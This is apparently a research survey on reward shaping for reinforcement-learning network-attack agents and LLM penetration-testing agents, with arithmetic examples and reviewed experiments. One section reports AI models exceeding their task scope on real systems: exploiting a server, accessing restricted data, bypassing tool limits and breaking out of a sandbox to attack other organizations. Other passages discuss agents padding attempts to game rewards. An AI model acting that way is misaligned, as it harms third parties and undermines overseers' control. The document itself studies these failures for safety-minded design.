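In the two scenarios without the disruption action, the intermediate rewards do little to encourage taking extra hosts. The conditions depend on whether the attacker has reached any enterprise server, so a second one earns nothing more. Under the original reward, each additional server earned another 1 per step.

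An attacker still collects more r₂ rewards by completing a stage early, and compromising an off-path host could be the quickest way to do so. Suppose r₂ is the same throughout the tree, and an off-path server completes the second stage m steps sooner but delays the target by d steps. The attacker gains m rewards for the second stage and loses d rewards for each of the third and fourth. Ignoring r₁ and discounting, the detour is worthwhile if m > 2d. That seems unlikely on this network, because the two enterprise servers an attacker can reach first both require the same number of actions.

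In the disruption scenarios, by contrast, the four parts of the reward form a sequence, so an attacker must disrupt three of the 13 nodes before it can earn anything for reaching the operational server. The designers have changed the base reward itself by adding a condition that isn't in the stated goal.

The attacker can probably collect payments for more than three nodes. Each node has its own branch, and the total reward is the sum over all the branches that run, so disrupting a fourth node should add as much reward as disrupting the third. This takes one action. If r₂ is the same throughout, the one-step delay loses at most three payments, one for each later part of the tree, and the extra node makes up for them within about three steps. In this simulator, an attacker can't advance its attack on a node while disrupting it, so it also has a reason to disrupt nodes it doesn't need.

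As with the disruption goal in Continuous CyberBattleSim, a count of captured hosts would miss this harm, because the attacker can stop a node's service without taking the node over.

Potteiger and colleagues included the disruption stage because they expected it to help the attacker reach the target. It may have done so against KEEP on the original network, where success rose from 0 to 0.43 once the action and its stage were added. In the other three comparisons, attackers that were given their stage succeeded less often with disruption than without it (0.61 against 0.66, 0.67 against 0.72, and 0.63 against 0.71). A larger set of actions is harder to learn, which could explain some of the drop. But an attacker that didn't have to use the new action could have matched the higher figures, so in those three cases the compulsory disruption wasn't needed to reach the target at those rates.

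## Language-model attack agents: step rewards inside a trajectory score

An agent in NASim or CAGE Challenge 2 picks each action from a fixed list, but a language model writes its own commands and reads the output of each before writing the next. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes three ways to build an attack agent from such a model: writing better prompts, fine-tuning the model on records of human attacks, and training it by reinforcement learning on exercises whose outcome a program can check. Only reinforcement learning lets the model find attacks that no human wrote down for it.

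The usual exercise is capture the flag. The flag is a secret string that the agent can read only after a successful attack, so producing it proves success. Dreadnode's *Reward recipes*, the documentation for a commercial training service, describes a checker that stores a hash of the flag (a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the string). By default, the agent receives 1 if its answer has the same hash and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that breaks into five machines it didn't need on the way to the flag therefore receives the same reward as one that goes straight there.

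### Comparing attempts at the same exercise

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same exercise several times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the attempts that beat the group's average, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. If attempt i has the score Rᵢ, its advantage is

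Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Some versions leave out the division. When the score covers the whole attempt, every command in it gets the same advantage, including commands that contributed nothing.

If only capturing the flag earns a reward, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every score equals the group's average. With a 5% success rate and groups of four attempts, about 81% of groups will fail entirely. Designers therefore have the same reason to add rewards for progress as they do in the simulators.

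### Pentest-R1

*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters in two stages. The first used more than 500 walkthroughs, in which experts record how they solved exercises on platforms such as Hack The Box. The researchers extracted the commands and their output, had another language model write a plausible thought to precede each command, and proofread the results. For each of about 14,000 steps, the model had to produce the next thought and command. It earned 1.0 for matching the expert's command exactly, less for a similar command, and up to 0.8 for the right layout and step number. This stage gives an agent no reason to widen an attack beyond what the expert did, since only the expert's command earns the full reward.

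In the second stage, the model attacked live exercises from a collection called InterCode-CTF. It made four attempts at each, with eight turns per attempt, and earned these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Captures the flag | 1.0 |
| Valid command that runs successfully | 0.1 |
| Malformed or failed command | −0.1 |
| Attempt ends with a wrong flag | −0.2 |

The score of an attempt is the plain sum of these amounts, with no discounting, and GRPO compares the four scores.

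Kong and colleagues tested the model on two other collections, AutoPenBench with 33 exercises and Cybench with 40. They counted an exercise as solved if at least one of three tries succeeded.

| Reinforcement training | AutoPenBench solved | Cybench solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| First stage only | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Second stage only | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Both stages | 24.2% | 15.0% |

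The two stages together did better than either alone, although the counts are small (24.2% is eight exercises, and 15.0% is six). The result is also no longer remarkable, since *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 walkthroughs raised its AutoPenBench completion to 72.72%. More importantly for the question of shaping, every run of the second stage included the step rewards, so the gain from that stage could come from those rewards, from the flag reward, or from both.

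### Why shaping cancels

Potential-based shaping has no effect with this kind of scoring, although it would seem a natural replacement for the 0.1 reward per valid command.

This example reuses the three-host network, with rewards on the scale that language-model recipes use. The agent starts with a foothold on one machine, and G holds a flag worth 1. Each action lowers the score by 0.1, and an attempt ends when the agent gets the flag or has taken three actions. One design adds a bonus of 0.3 for compromising A and another 0.3 for compromising B, and the agent keeps these bonuses. The other sets a potential of 0.3 for each host the agent holds, including the foothold, and resets the potential to zero at the end. The table gives the scores of three attempts under each design, with the difference from the group's average in brackets.

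| Attempt | Base reward only | With kept bonuses | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then G | 0.8 (+0.4) | 1.1 (+0.2) | 0.5 (+0.4) |
| A, then B, then G | 0.7 (+0.3) | 1.3 (+0.4) | 0.4 (+0.3) |
| A, then B, then a failed exploit on G | −0.3 (−0.7) | 0.3 (−0.6) | −0.6 (−0.7) |
| Group average | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The bonuses move the detour from second place to first. The shaping adds 0.3 for A in each attempt and another 0.3 for B in the two attempts that take B, but the last step subtracts the value of everything the attacker holds, which is 0.6 in the first attempt and 0.9 in the others. The shaping therefore totals −0.3 in every attempt.

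By the theorem, shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to the score of every attempt that starts in state s₀. The group's average changes by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes this term. The standard deviation doesn't change. Each command therefore gets the same advantage it would have had without shaping, so shaping neither speeds up nor harms training.

If a step reward in a published recipe changes this kind of training, it must give different totals to attempts from the same start, so it can't be potential-based shaping that meets the terminal condition. This applies to any step reward that lets the model learn when all its attempts fail, which is usually why the designer added it. Such a reward might still be harmless on a particular network, as a small enough bonus is in NASim.

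The cancellation requires every attempt to begin in the same state, the terminal condition to hold at the turn limit too, and the discount factors to match. These details are easy to get wrong in code. If the shaping uses γ = 0.99 but the program adds up the rewards without discounting, each attempt also loses (1 − γ)Φ for every state between its start and its end. In the example, this creates a small penalty for holding hosts, 0.006 for the direct route and 0.015 for each of the other two.

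The table also shows that whole-attempt scoring can favor an unnecessary break-in even without step rewards. Under the base reward alone, the detour through B scores 0.3 above the group average because one attempt failed, so training on this group makes the break-in at B more likely. The detour falls below the average only when most attempts succeed. In a group of just the two successful attempts, it scores 0.05 below. An agent that compromises useless hosts early in training may therefore be repeating what it did in its first successful attempts.

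### Scoring each command separately

Other methods give each command its own score, usually the sum of all rewards from that command to the end of the attempt. Shaping then subtracts Φ(s) from the score, where s is the state in which the agent issued the command. In the example, this lowers the score of the second command in each attempt by 0.6 and the score of the third by 0.9.

As before, the shaping cancels if the method compares only commands that the agent issued from the same state. It doesn't cancel when the method compares commands from different states, and there it can help, because a command issued when the attacker already holds most of the route tends to score high even if it is poor. Subtracting a well-chosen potential removes some of that advantage, so the score depends more on the command itself. The subtraction doesn't change the average direction of training over many attempts,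 provided the method doesn't also rescale the scores, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on which command the agent chose.

Shaping can help more with methods such as PPO, which train a second network to predict the remaining return. While those predictions are still poor, the shaping reward for taking A reaches the agent immediately, whereas the flag reward takes many updates to propagate back from the end of the trajectory. Once the predictions are accurate, they include the −Φ(s) term and the effect disappears.

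This assumes that a command's score includes the later rewards. If a method used only the reward from the command's own step, the break-in at B in the second attempt would score 0.2 and the capture of the flag would score 0. The theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns returns, which include the final repayment. A bonus that the agent keeps is still unsafe when each command is scored separately. From A, going straight to G is worth 0.9, but taking B first is worth −0.1 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.1.

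### A reward for valid commands favours longer attempts

Pentest-R1's second stage fails the third step of the test, because attempts from the same start collect different totals for valid commands. For the fourth step, an extra valid, harmless command earns 0.1 and carries no penalty. An agent that runs two such commands and captures the flag on its third turn scores 1.2. If it runs five more harmless commands before the capture, it scores 1.7. The highest-scoring policy therefore uses all eight turns and captures the flag on the last.

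The step rewards can also outweigh the flag when the attack involves trial and error. An agent that has five failed commands and two successful ones before it captures the flag scores

1.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7

while an agent that runs eight harmless commands and never submits a flag scores 0.8. If both attempts fall in the same group, training favours the one that achieved nothing. An optimal agent wouldn't make this mistake, since it could pad the attempt and capture the flag as well, but an agent that rarely finds the flag might settle there.

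Shrinking the step reward doesn't remove the problem if the training method divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose all four attempts capture the flag without errors, on turns 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their scores are 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A step reward of 0.001 instead of 0.1 would give the same advantages. When every attempt succeeds, the flag reward cancels and the advantages depend only on the padding. A large flag reward then doesn't discourage padding if an extra command raises the score on net.

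*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) addresses a related problem. Its reward gives 1.0 for the correct flag and 0.1 for an answer in the right format, and the model makes eight attempts at each challenge. If none of them finds the flag, the format reward can account for most of the difference between their scores. The researchers added deductions to keep the model from settling for such superficial rewards, and penalized it for inventing a flag.

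It is unclear whether Pentest-R1 learned to pad its attempts. Kong and colleagues report that the trained model used 31% fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on Cybench than the untrained one, and they take this as a sign of more direct solutions. This is some evidence against padding, but reasoning made up more than 81% of the trained model's tokens, so shorter reasoning could have lowered the total even if the model issued more commands.

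On a network with several machines, this reward would give 0.1 for a successful exploit against an off-path host, the same as for listing the files in a directory, so it encourages the agent to fill its available turns with any actions that work. The base reward doesn't discourage such an exploit either, since it neither penalizes actions nor discounts future rewards. A designer who wants a narrow attack has to add a penalty to the base reward.

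### A reward per discovery favours wider ones

Dreadnode's service can also reward events during an attack, and it has three ready-made settings for this. `goal_only_v1` combines a bonus for success with penalties for stalling, errors and reaching the step limit. `discovery_v1` adds bonuses for discovering hosts, acquiring credentials and escalating privileges. `heuristic_v1` rewards similar discoveries, as well as written reasoning and tool output. Customers can change the weights or build their own reward. The documentation reports no experiments on how agents behave under any of these options.

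The goal-only setting passes the test if the designer counts its penalties as part of the task, because no payment rises with the number of machines. (A penalty for stalling could still encourage activity for its own sake, depending on what counts as a stall.)

The discovery bonuses are intermediate rewards whenever the goal is narrower than mapping the whole network. Dreadnode doesn't list the default weights, but an example custom reward gives 0.15 for discovering a host, 1.5 for success, −0.5 for an error and 0.02 for written reasoning. Suppose these rewards add up and each host counts once. Without the reasoning reward, an attempt that discovers three hosts and succeeds scores 1.95, and one that discovers eight and succeeds scores 2.7. An attempt that discovers 14 but never reaches the goal scores 2.1 if it ends without an error, which is more than the successful attempt that discovered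 three.

In NASim, where every action carries a penalty, a break-in had to reveal several new hosts before the discovery bonuses made it worthwhile. The Dreadnode example has no penalty for successful actions, so if the agent has enough time, a break-in is worthwhile even if it reveals only one host that the agent would otherwise have missed. Adding a penalty of 0.05 per action would raise the minimum to two hosts for a break-in that takes three actions.

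Bonuses for credentials and privileges may encourage break-ins more directly. An agent must get into an off-path host before it can escalate privileges there, and it can read many credentials only after entering the machines that store them.

### Paying for the furthest point reached

*Mastermind* (2026) uses milestones in a way that avoids much of this. It trains a model to write strategies for reproducing known software vulnerabilities, which another component carries out. Success alone proved too sparse a reward, so the score depends on the highest of seven milestones that an attempt reaches. The last milestone adds 4.0 points, more than the total reward for reaching the third. The score also includes smaller terms for strategy length and for attempts that are invalid or run out of time.

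The task involves no network, but the same design would suit a network attack. If stealing a credential were a milestone, stealing a second one would earn nothing more. And since only the highest milestone counts, every attempt that reaches the goal would receive the same milestone reward, whichever hosts it had compromised on the way. This is better than the one-time stage rewards discussed for CyberBattleSim, where an agent could raise the score of a successful attack by completing an earlier stage it didn't need.

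Attempts that fall short of the goal still receive different rewards depending on how far they got. This makes the milestones useful in training, but it also means they aren't potential-based. An attacker that is unlikely to reach the goal could therefore break into an off-path host because that is the easiest way to reach a middle milestone.

*Mastermind* also takes the logarithm of the milestone reward before adding the other terms. This keeps the milestones in the same order but raises the value of a safe plan relative to a risky one. For example, an even chance of 8 points or nothing averages 4 points, which is more than a certain 3. With log(1 + r), the gamble averages about 1.10 and the certain 3 becomes about 1.39.

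Rewarding speed to discourage padding may make agents less reliable. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) compares four reward designs for agents trained to gain full control of a Linux machine. Two of the designs included a bonus tied to the number of rounds the agent used. After 1,000 training steps, adding the bonus had lowered success on unfamiliar machines from 83% to 75% in one comparison and from 87% to 79% in the other. Agents with the bonus often tried familiar exploits in the first round, before they had seen any evidence that the machine was vulnerable.

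Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so either drop could be chance, though two drops of the same size are less likely to be. At their best checkpoints, the four designs were within three points of one another. The experiment used single machines, so it can't show whether agents on a network would attack more hosts. It does suggest that an efficiency reward meant to reduce wasted effort can produce more indiscriminate attacks.

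### Unintended actions on real systems

Language models have also gone beyond their tasks on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link shorteners to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September.

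Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate incident, which happened during capture-the-flag tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations.

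Anthropic has linked some earlier incidents to training, but through a different mechanism from the one examined here. In July, it reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security evaluations. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) hypothesized that these incidents were partly related to training exercises that a model could pass by cheating. To test this, the company trained a model on 80 exercises with that flaw. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems. The same model before that training and several public Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic says it doesn't consider cheating the sole cause.

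The August experiment is evidence about flawed exercises, where an agent can cheat to get the reward without doing the task. It provides little evidence about whether bonuses for hosts or credentials make a model attack more widely. An agent that breaks into host B for a bonus is doing what the designer chose to reward, and removing every opportunity to cheat would leave that incentive in place.

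## What experiments with sparse and potential-based rewards have found

The arithmetic so far shows which attacks a reward function favours, but it takes experiments to show what agents learn from it. Nearly all the relevant experiments train defenders, and their results apply only partly to attackers. The learning algorithms are the same, but a defender starts with a network in good order and tries to keep it that way, while an attacker starts far from its goal.

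### Five rewards for a defender

The largest comparison comes from Bates and colleagues, who trained defenders in two simulators. The simpler one, Yawning Titan, represents a network as a graph, in this case a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. A scripted attacker enters at a fixed node. On each step it attacks with 90% probability and otherwise does nothing, and its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network or restore a node, and in some experiments it can also place a decoy. The other simulator, MiniCAGE, is a faster and corrected version of CAGE Challenge 2, and the attacker they used in it was the scripted BLine.

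They trained 25 defenders for each combination of reward and setting and tested each one over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. To compare defenders trained on different rewards, they scored every defender by the number of compromised nodes. The score uses the larger of two counts, one from the middle of each step and one from the end, because a count at the end alone would miss any node that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step.

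The table gives the average score for each reward and the average over the worst 5% of episodes. Lower scores are better. All figures are for PPO. The Yawning Titan figures include decoys and are averaged over all network sizes and three orders of play (attacker first, defender first and random).

| Defender's reward per step | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
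|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| −1 if every node is compromised (in MiniCAGE, if the attacker disrupts the server) | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Both of the above | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 for each compromised node | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested |
| −1 for each compromised node, plus action costs (in MiniCAGE, the default reward) | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

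The first three rewards are sparse (the agent receives them in only a few kinds of state), and the last two are dense. In Yawning Titan, the two sparse rewards that include +1 for a clean network led to fewer than half as many compromised nodes as the dense rewards. On the 50-node network with the attacker moving first, all 25 defenders trained on the clean-network reward alone found the best policy, while none of the 50 trained on the dense rewards did.

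The pattern has exceptions. When the defender moved first and was trained with DQN, another learning algorithm, the penalty of 1 per compromised node gave the best average score (0.77, compared with 1.25 and 2.12 for the two best sparse rewards). In MiniCAGE, the clean-network reward only slightly outperformed the default reward, and its worst episodes were clearly worse. BLine disrupted the server 0.28 times per episode against defenders trained on the clean-network reward, compared with 0.03 times against those trained on the default reward.

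The evidence on reliability is also mixed. Performance fluctuated more than 20 times as much during training with the dense rewards. But this measure doesn't adjust for the size of the rewards, and the dense rewards are much larger, which may explain part of the gap. The clean-network reward and the penalty per node were equal on a second measure, which adjusts for scale and compares separate training runs.

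Defenders trained in MiniCAGE on a sparse clean-network reward restored hosts 66 times per episode, compared with 86 for the default reward, even though only the default reward penalizes restoring. This finding probably doesn't carry over to attackers. The defender with the sparse reward loses a point on every step that the network isn't clean, so a wasted action can reduce its total reward. An attacker rewarded only for reaching its target, with no action penalties or discounting, loses no reward by taking extra hosts first.

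### Bias or difficulty in learning

The bias that Bates and colleagues attribute to dense rewards may not explain the Yawning Titan results. If it did, it would support the concern about bonuses for attackers. But the dense penalty of 1 per compromised node is almost the same as the score. When the attacker moves first, the penalty also has the same best policy as the sparse clean-network reward, which is to restore the entry node as soon as the attacker takes it, so that every step ends with a clean network. That policy earns all 100 points under the sparse reward and loses nothing under the penalty.

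Defenders trained on the penalty still lost an average of 493 points per episode in this setting. Like the attackers trained on the original CAGE reward, they failed to find a policy that would have scored far better under their own reward. The shortfall therefore came from a failure to learn the best policy, not from a change in which policy was best.

The size of the penalties may be part of the cause. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added the same constant to the sparse reward on every step. This can't change the best policy when every episode lasts 100 steps, but at first it had a large effect on how well the defenders learned. The standard PPO code puts a shared limit on updates to the prediction of future reward and the choice of actions, so large prediction errors left little room for learning which actions to take. Once the researchers separated the two updates and tuned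 the settings, the effect largely disappeared when the order of play was fixed. Large penalties for many compromised nodes could cause the same problem.

These results show that two rewards with the same best policy can produce very different agents, which matters for potential-based shaping. They provide little evidence about whether a bonus makes an attacker compromise more hosts, because the attackers in both simulators follow fixed scripts. Any difference in the number of compromised nodes comes from the defenders.

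### How often the agent meets its goal

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards only if they match the goal and come often enough, and the penalty for losing every node meets neither condition. It is the only event a defender can learn from, and it occurs less often as the defender improves. It also misses most compromises. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, defenders trained on this penalty lost 0.0 points per episode on average, the best possible score, while about nine nodes were compromised at a time.

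A reward can also match the goal but come too rarely. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, reports such a case in Yawning Titan. When the defender moves first and has no decoys, the network can be clean at the end of a step only if the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time. The table gives the average number of compromised nodes in that setting.

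| Nodes in the network | +1 if no node is compromised | −1 for each compromised node |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

The dense reward did better from 10 nodes upwards. When the defender had decoys, which let it block an attack in advance, the sparse reward did better at every size.

Most attackers rarely reach their goal early in training, because they have to find the whole route first. A defender starts on a clean network, so it can earn the reward from the first step, even before it has learned anything. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that sparse rewards work for defenders partly because each episode begins in or near the goal state.

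Although BLine follows a known route to the server, it disrupts the server only about once in 33 episodes, or 3,300 steps, against defenders trained on the default reward. An attacker that did this well from the start would receive about 750 such rewards in 2.5 million steps, the amount of training the MiniCAGE defenders received. A defender can earn 100 rewards in a single episode. The success of sparse rewards in defence therefore doesn't show that attackers can do without intermediate rewards on large or well-defended networks.

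None of the five rewards is potential-based. Bates and colleagues call it an open question whether a suitable potential can exist when the defender sees only part of the network. The guarantee should still hold in that case, since it also covers agents with a partial view and a simulator can calculate the potential from the full state. It is less clear how much an agent can learn from rewards whose causes it cannot see.

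### A potential with the same value at every ending

In *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, Ngo (2026) applied shaping to a defensive task and proved that the shaping satisfies the terminal condition. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on a Windows network. The thesis represents it as a graph in which each link is a permission or weakness that could let an intruder move from one account or machine to another.

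A program queries the network's administrator about one link at a time, and the administrator replies that it can be removed or must stay. The episode ends when either the links that must stay form a complete path from an ordinary account to a highly privileged one, or the removable links form a cut, a set whose removal blocks every such path. Each question subtracts 1 from the reward and there is no discounting, so the best policy uses as few questions as possible.

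The potential measures how much the answers have settled. Let P be the number of paths between the two accounts and C the number of minimal cuts, those that would no longer block every path if any link were left out. Each removable link rules out the paths that use it, and each link that must stay rules out the cuts that contain it. If the answers so far have ruled out p paths and c cuts, the measure is

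g = PC − (P − p)(C − c)

At the start, g is 0. If the episode ends with a cut, every path contains a removable link, so p = P. If it ends with a path, every minimal cut contains a link on that path, so c = C. In both cases the product is zero and g = PC.

For example, suppose two separate routes lead to the privileged account and each has two links. Then P = 2 and C = 4, because a minimal cut takes one link from each route. Here are two possible episodes:

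| Question | First episode | g | Second episode | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First link of route 1 can go | 4 | First link of route 1 can go | 4 |
| 2 | First link of route 2 can go | 8 | First link of route 2 must stay | 6 |
| 3 | (ended with a cut) | | Second link of route 2 must stay | 8 |

The episodes differ in length and outcome, but g rises by 8 in both. Shaping based on g therefore adds the same total reward to each, which is enough to preserve the best policy when there is no discounting. A count of captured hosts can rise by different amounts in different episodes, so it needs the explicit reset.

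Counting every path and cut takes too long on large graphs, so Ngo uses a sample. As long as the sample stays fixed, the guarantee still holds, and the sample affects only how useful the guidance is. This is because a completed cut rules out every path in the sample and a completed path rules out every cut in it, so g still ends at the same value.

(The thesis defines the shaping reward as g before the question minus g after it. Taken literally, this gives the largest immediate penalty to the questions that settle the most. The best policy is the same with either sign, but the opposite one would encourage progress.)

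Ngo tested the method on ten graphs, six from real or synthetic Active Directory networks and four from roads and power grids. The full method needed an average of 2.96 questions with the learning algorithm SAC and 3.11 with PPO. Without shaping, it needed about 10% more questions with SAC and 3% more with PPO, or roughly 0.3 and 0.1 questions. By contrast, removing a simple hand-written strategy that guided early training more than doubled the number of questions. The shaping comparison has no error ranges, and the PPO difference in particular is so small that it could be due to chance.

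The experiment has no attacker, so it can't show how shaping affects the number of hosts captured. The proof is the useful part for a designer of attack agents, because it holds for a task with many possible endings, whichever one the agent reaches.

### Shaping when each side responds to the other

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) used potential-based shaping on attackers in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*. They trained attackers and defenders against each other with double oracle, a method that keeps a pool of policies for each side. In every round, each side trains a new policy against the opponent's current mixture, a set of probabilities for choosing among the policies in the opponent's pool. The new policies join the pools, and the program recalculates the best mixtures. The process stops when neither side can find a better response. Long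 training took about a day per round, so the researchers wanted shaping to speed it up.

They built the potential from the value functions of all the agents they had trained in earlier rounds. A value function estimates the future return from each state. They put these estimates on a common scale and combined them, weighting each one by its policy's weight in the current mixture. A state therefore has a high potential if the agents with the most weight have high value estimates for it.

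While one side trains, the other side's mixture stays fixed. The opponent is then effectively part of the environment, so the theorem for a single agent applies and shaping leaves the best responses unchanged. (The theorem in the study doesn't mention the potential of final states. Episodes in CAGE Challenge 2 stop at a step limit, so the guarantee also depends on how the code treats that limit.)

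Against any given defender, potential-based shaping doesn't change which attacks are best. The best attack can still change from round to round if the defender changes. For example, capturing a second server might be useless against one defender but necessary against another that keeps restoring the first. Shaping also leaves the equilibria of the whole game unchanged, though it can influence which one training reaches. Because the two sides' rewards in this game sum to zero, every equilibrium is worth the same to the attacker, but two equilibria could still involve different numbers of captured hosts.

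The table gives the average payoff in CAGE Challenge 2 with and without shaping. Higher is better for both sides.

| Agent | Training | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 10 runs of 1.5 million steps | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Attacker | 1 run of 5 million steps | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| Defender | 10 runs of 1.5 million steps | −38.3 | −29.8 |
| Defender | 1 run of 5 million steps | −29.5 | −27.8 |

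The shorter runs continued from agents that had already trained, and the longer ones started from scratch. In the shorter runs, shaping made a significant difference for defenders but not for attackers, whether at full strength or at half strength (24.9). In CAGE Challenge 4, a larger version of the problem, the first attacker trained without shaping did slightly more damage than the one trained with it. These results provide little evidence that shaping helped attackers learn.

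The shaping also couldn't have made the attacks narrower than the base reward favours. Palmer and colleagues gave the attacker the full negative of the defender's reward, so it was rewarded for holding hosts and received 1 whenever the defender restored one. Adding potential-based shaping to these intermediate rewards doesn't change which attack is optimal, so any incentive to hold off-path servers remains.

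One attacker in the study had privileged access to an enterprise server on about 60% of steps and repeatedly forced the defender to restore hosts. The defender lost 118 points per episode as a result. If episodes lasted 100 steps, the attacker's access to that server would account for about 60 of those points. The server may lie on the route to the target, so compromising it wasn't clearly unnecessary, but the attacker earned much of its reward without disrupting anything.

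### Direct evidence on attackers

No published study appears to have trained the same attacker with and without potential-based shaping and counted the hosts it compromised. Palmer and colleagues come closest. They trained attackers both ways and recorded how often one of them had access to each host, but they used those records only to compare two defences.

This is partly because attackers receive less attention in general. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) describes learned attackers as "significantly underexplored compared to defensive applications". It also notes that reward shaping based on attack stages can make training more stable but may lead agents to exploit the reward.

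Existing simulators would be enough for the missing experiment, which would compare three rewards on the same networks: the base reward alone, the base reward plus a bonus for each host, and the base reward plus the same bonus in potential-based form. The networks would need reachable off-path hosts, which rules out ToyCTF. The defender would have to be absent or identical in all three cases, because it also affects how much access the attacker gains. In MiniCAGE, changing only the defender's training reward reduced the BLine attacker's privileged access from 34 instances per episode to 22.

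The count should include every different host the attacker takes during an episode. Bates and colleagues' score counts the nodes compromised at one time, so it would be the same for an attacker that holds one host throughout and one that loses a host and takes another.

In theory, with the costs and bonuses of the three-host network, a fully trained attacker that keeps its bonuses should compromise every off-path host it can reach before finishing. If it is trained with the base reward alone or the potential-based form instead, it should compromise no off-path host that it knows to be useless.

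That prediction doesn't cover agents that are still learning. An agent that hasn't yet learned to expect the final subtraction might compromise more hosts under potential-based shaping than under the base reward alone. The experiment would have to count compromised hosts throughout training, as well as at the end, to detect this.

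## Rewriting a bonus in the safe form, and what that leaves unprotected

A designer can choose among several potentials, and the choice largely determines how many useless hosts an agent compromises while it is still learning.

### Repaying the bonuses or pricing the rest of the attack

The most direct choice is the potential from the earlier examples, which is 5 for every host the attacker holds and zero at the end, so the agent loses the bonuses it earned.

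A designer can instead set the potential to minus the estimated cost of finishing the attack. Each compromise in the three-host network costs 3 and the attacker needs two to finish, so the potential is −6 at the start, −3 once the attacker holds A, and 0 at the end. Taking B as well as A leaves the potential at −3, because B brings the attacker no closer to G.

The table gives the total reward for each step, including the base reward.

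| Step | Potential counts hosts | Potential is minus the remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 2 | 0 |
| Take B | 2 | −3 |
| Take G straight after A | 92 | 100 |
| Take G after A and B | 87 | 100 |
| Return, direct route | 94 | 100 |
| Return, route through B | 91 | 97 |

Under both potentials the direct route wins by 3, as it does under the base reward. The difference lies in when B starts to look bad. With the host count, B earns 2, exactly like A, and the loss appears only when the agent takes G. With the remaining cost, B loses 3 immediately while A breaks even, so this potential also steers the learner away from B. (Doubling it would raise the reward for A to 3 and leave B at −3.)

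Discounting distorts both potentials in long attacks. At γ = 0.9, an attacker that already holds nine hosts gets no shaping reward for a tenth under the host count, and it loses 4.5 on any step that captures nothing. The remaining cost instead rewards steps that achieve nothing. When the remaining cost is 30, the attacker earns 3 for such a step, so a failed exploit with a cost of 3 carries no net penalty. The shaping totals over a whole attack still cancel, but the rewards for individual steps guide the learner poorly.

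Estimating the remaining cost requires a map of the network, which the simulator has even if the agent doesn't. For each network it generates, the simulator could divide each exploit's cost by its success rate and then find the lowest-cost chain of exploits to the target. NASim already looks for the shortest route between subnets when it calculates its upper bound on the score. The agent would train with these estimates on many networks and then attack a new one without them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did this on their grids, computing distances from the full map during training and testing the agents on the task reward alone.

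They also found that the kind of distance matters. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap separated the agent from its goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. They scored learning by the area under the success curve, which would be 1 for an agent that always succeeded from the start. With the wider of two fields of view, agents averaged 0.56 without shaping, 0.45 with a potential based on straight-line distance and 0.84 with one based on the shortest walkable path. Straight-line distance led agents towards the lava instead of the gap. The equivalent mistake in a network would be to count the subnets between the attacker and the target and ignore the firewalls. The agent would then head for hosts that look close to the target but have no route to it.

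A program can also learn the potential and revise it during training. Bahrpeyma warns of an error that arises when the learning algorithm stores old steps and reuses them. Suppose the potential was −3 both before and after the agent took B, and the program has since revised both values to −2. Using both revised values gives a shaping reward of 0. Using the revised value only for after the step gives +1, a bonus for B that no later step cancels.

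### Paying for ordered subgoals

Someone who can't estimate costs may still know the stages of an attack. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, set the potential to a constant times the number of subgoals the agent has reached so far, in a fixed order. A potential that is high only in the subgoal states themselves works poorly, because the agent loses the reward as soon as it moves on. Theirs stays up after each subgoal. It depends on which states the agent has visited, and they proved that such a potential also leaves the best policy unchanged. (Their proof concerns a task that never ends, so an attack also needs the reset to zero.)

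In one study, ten volunteers, half of them computer science students, supplied the subgoals for two navigation tasks. The study's agents learned faster than agents that used subgoals in other ways.

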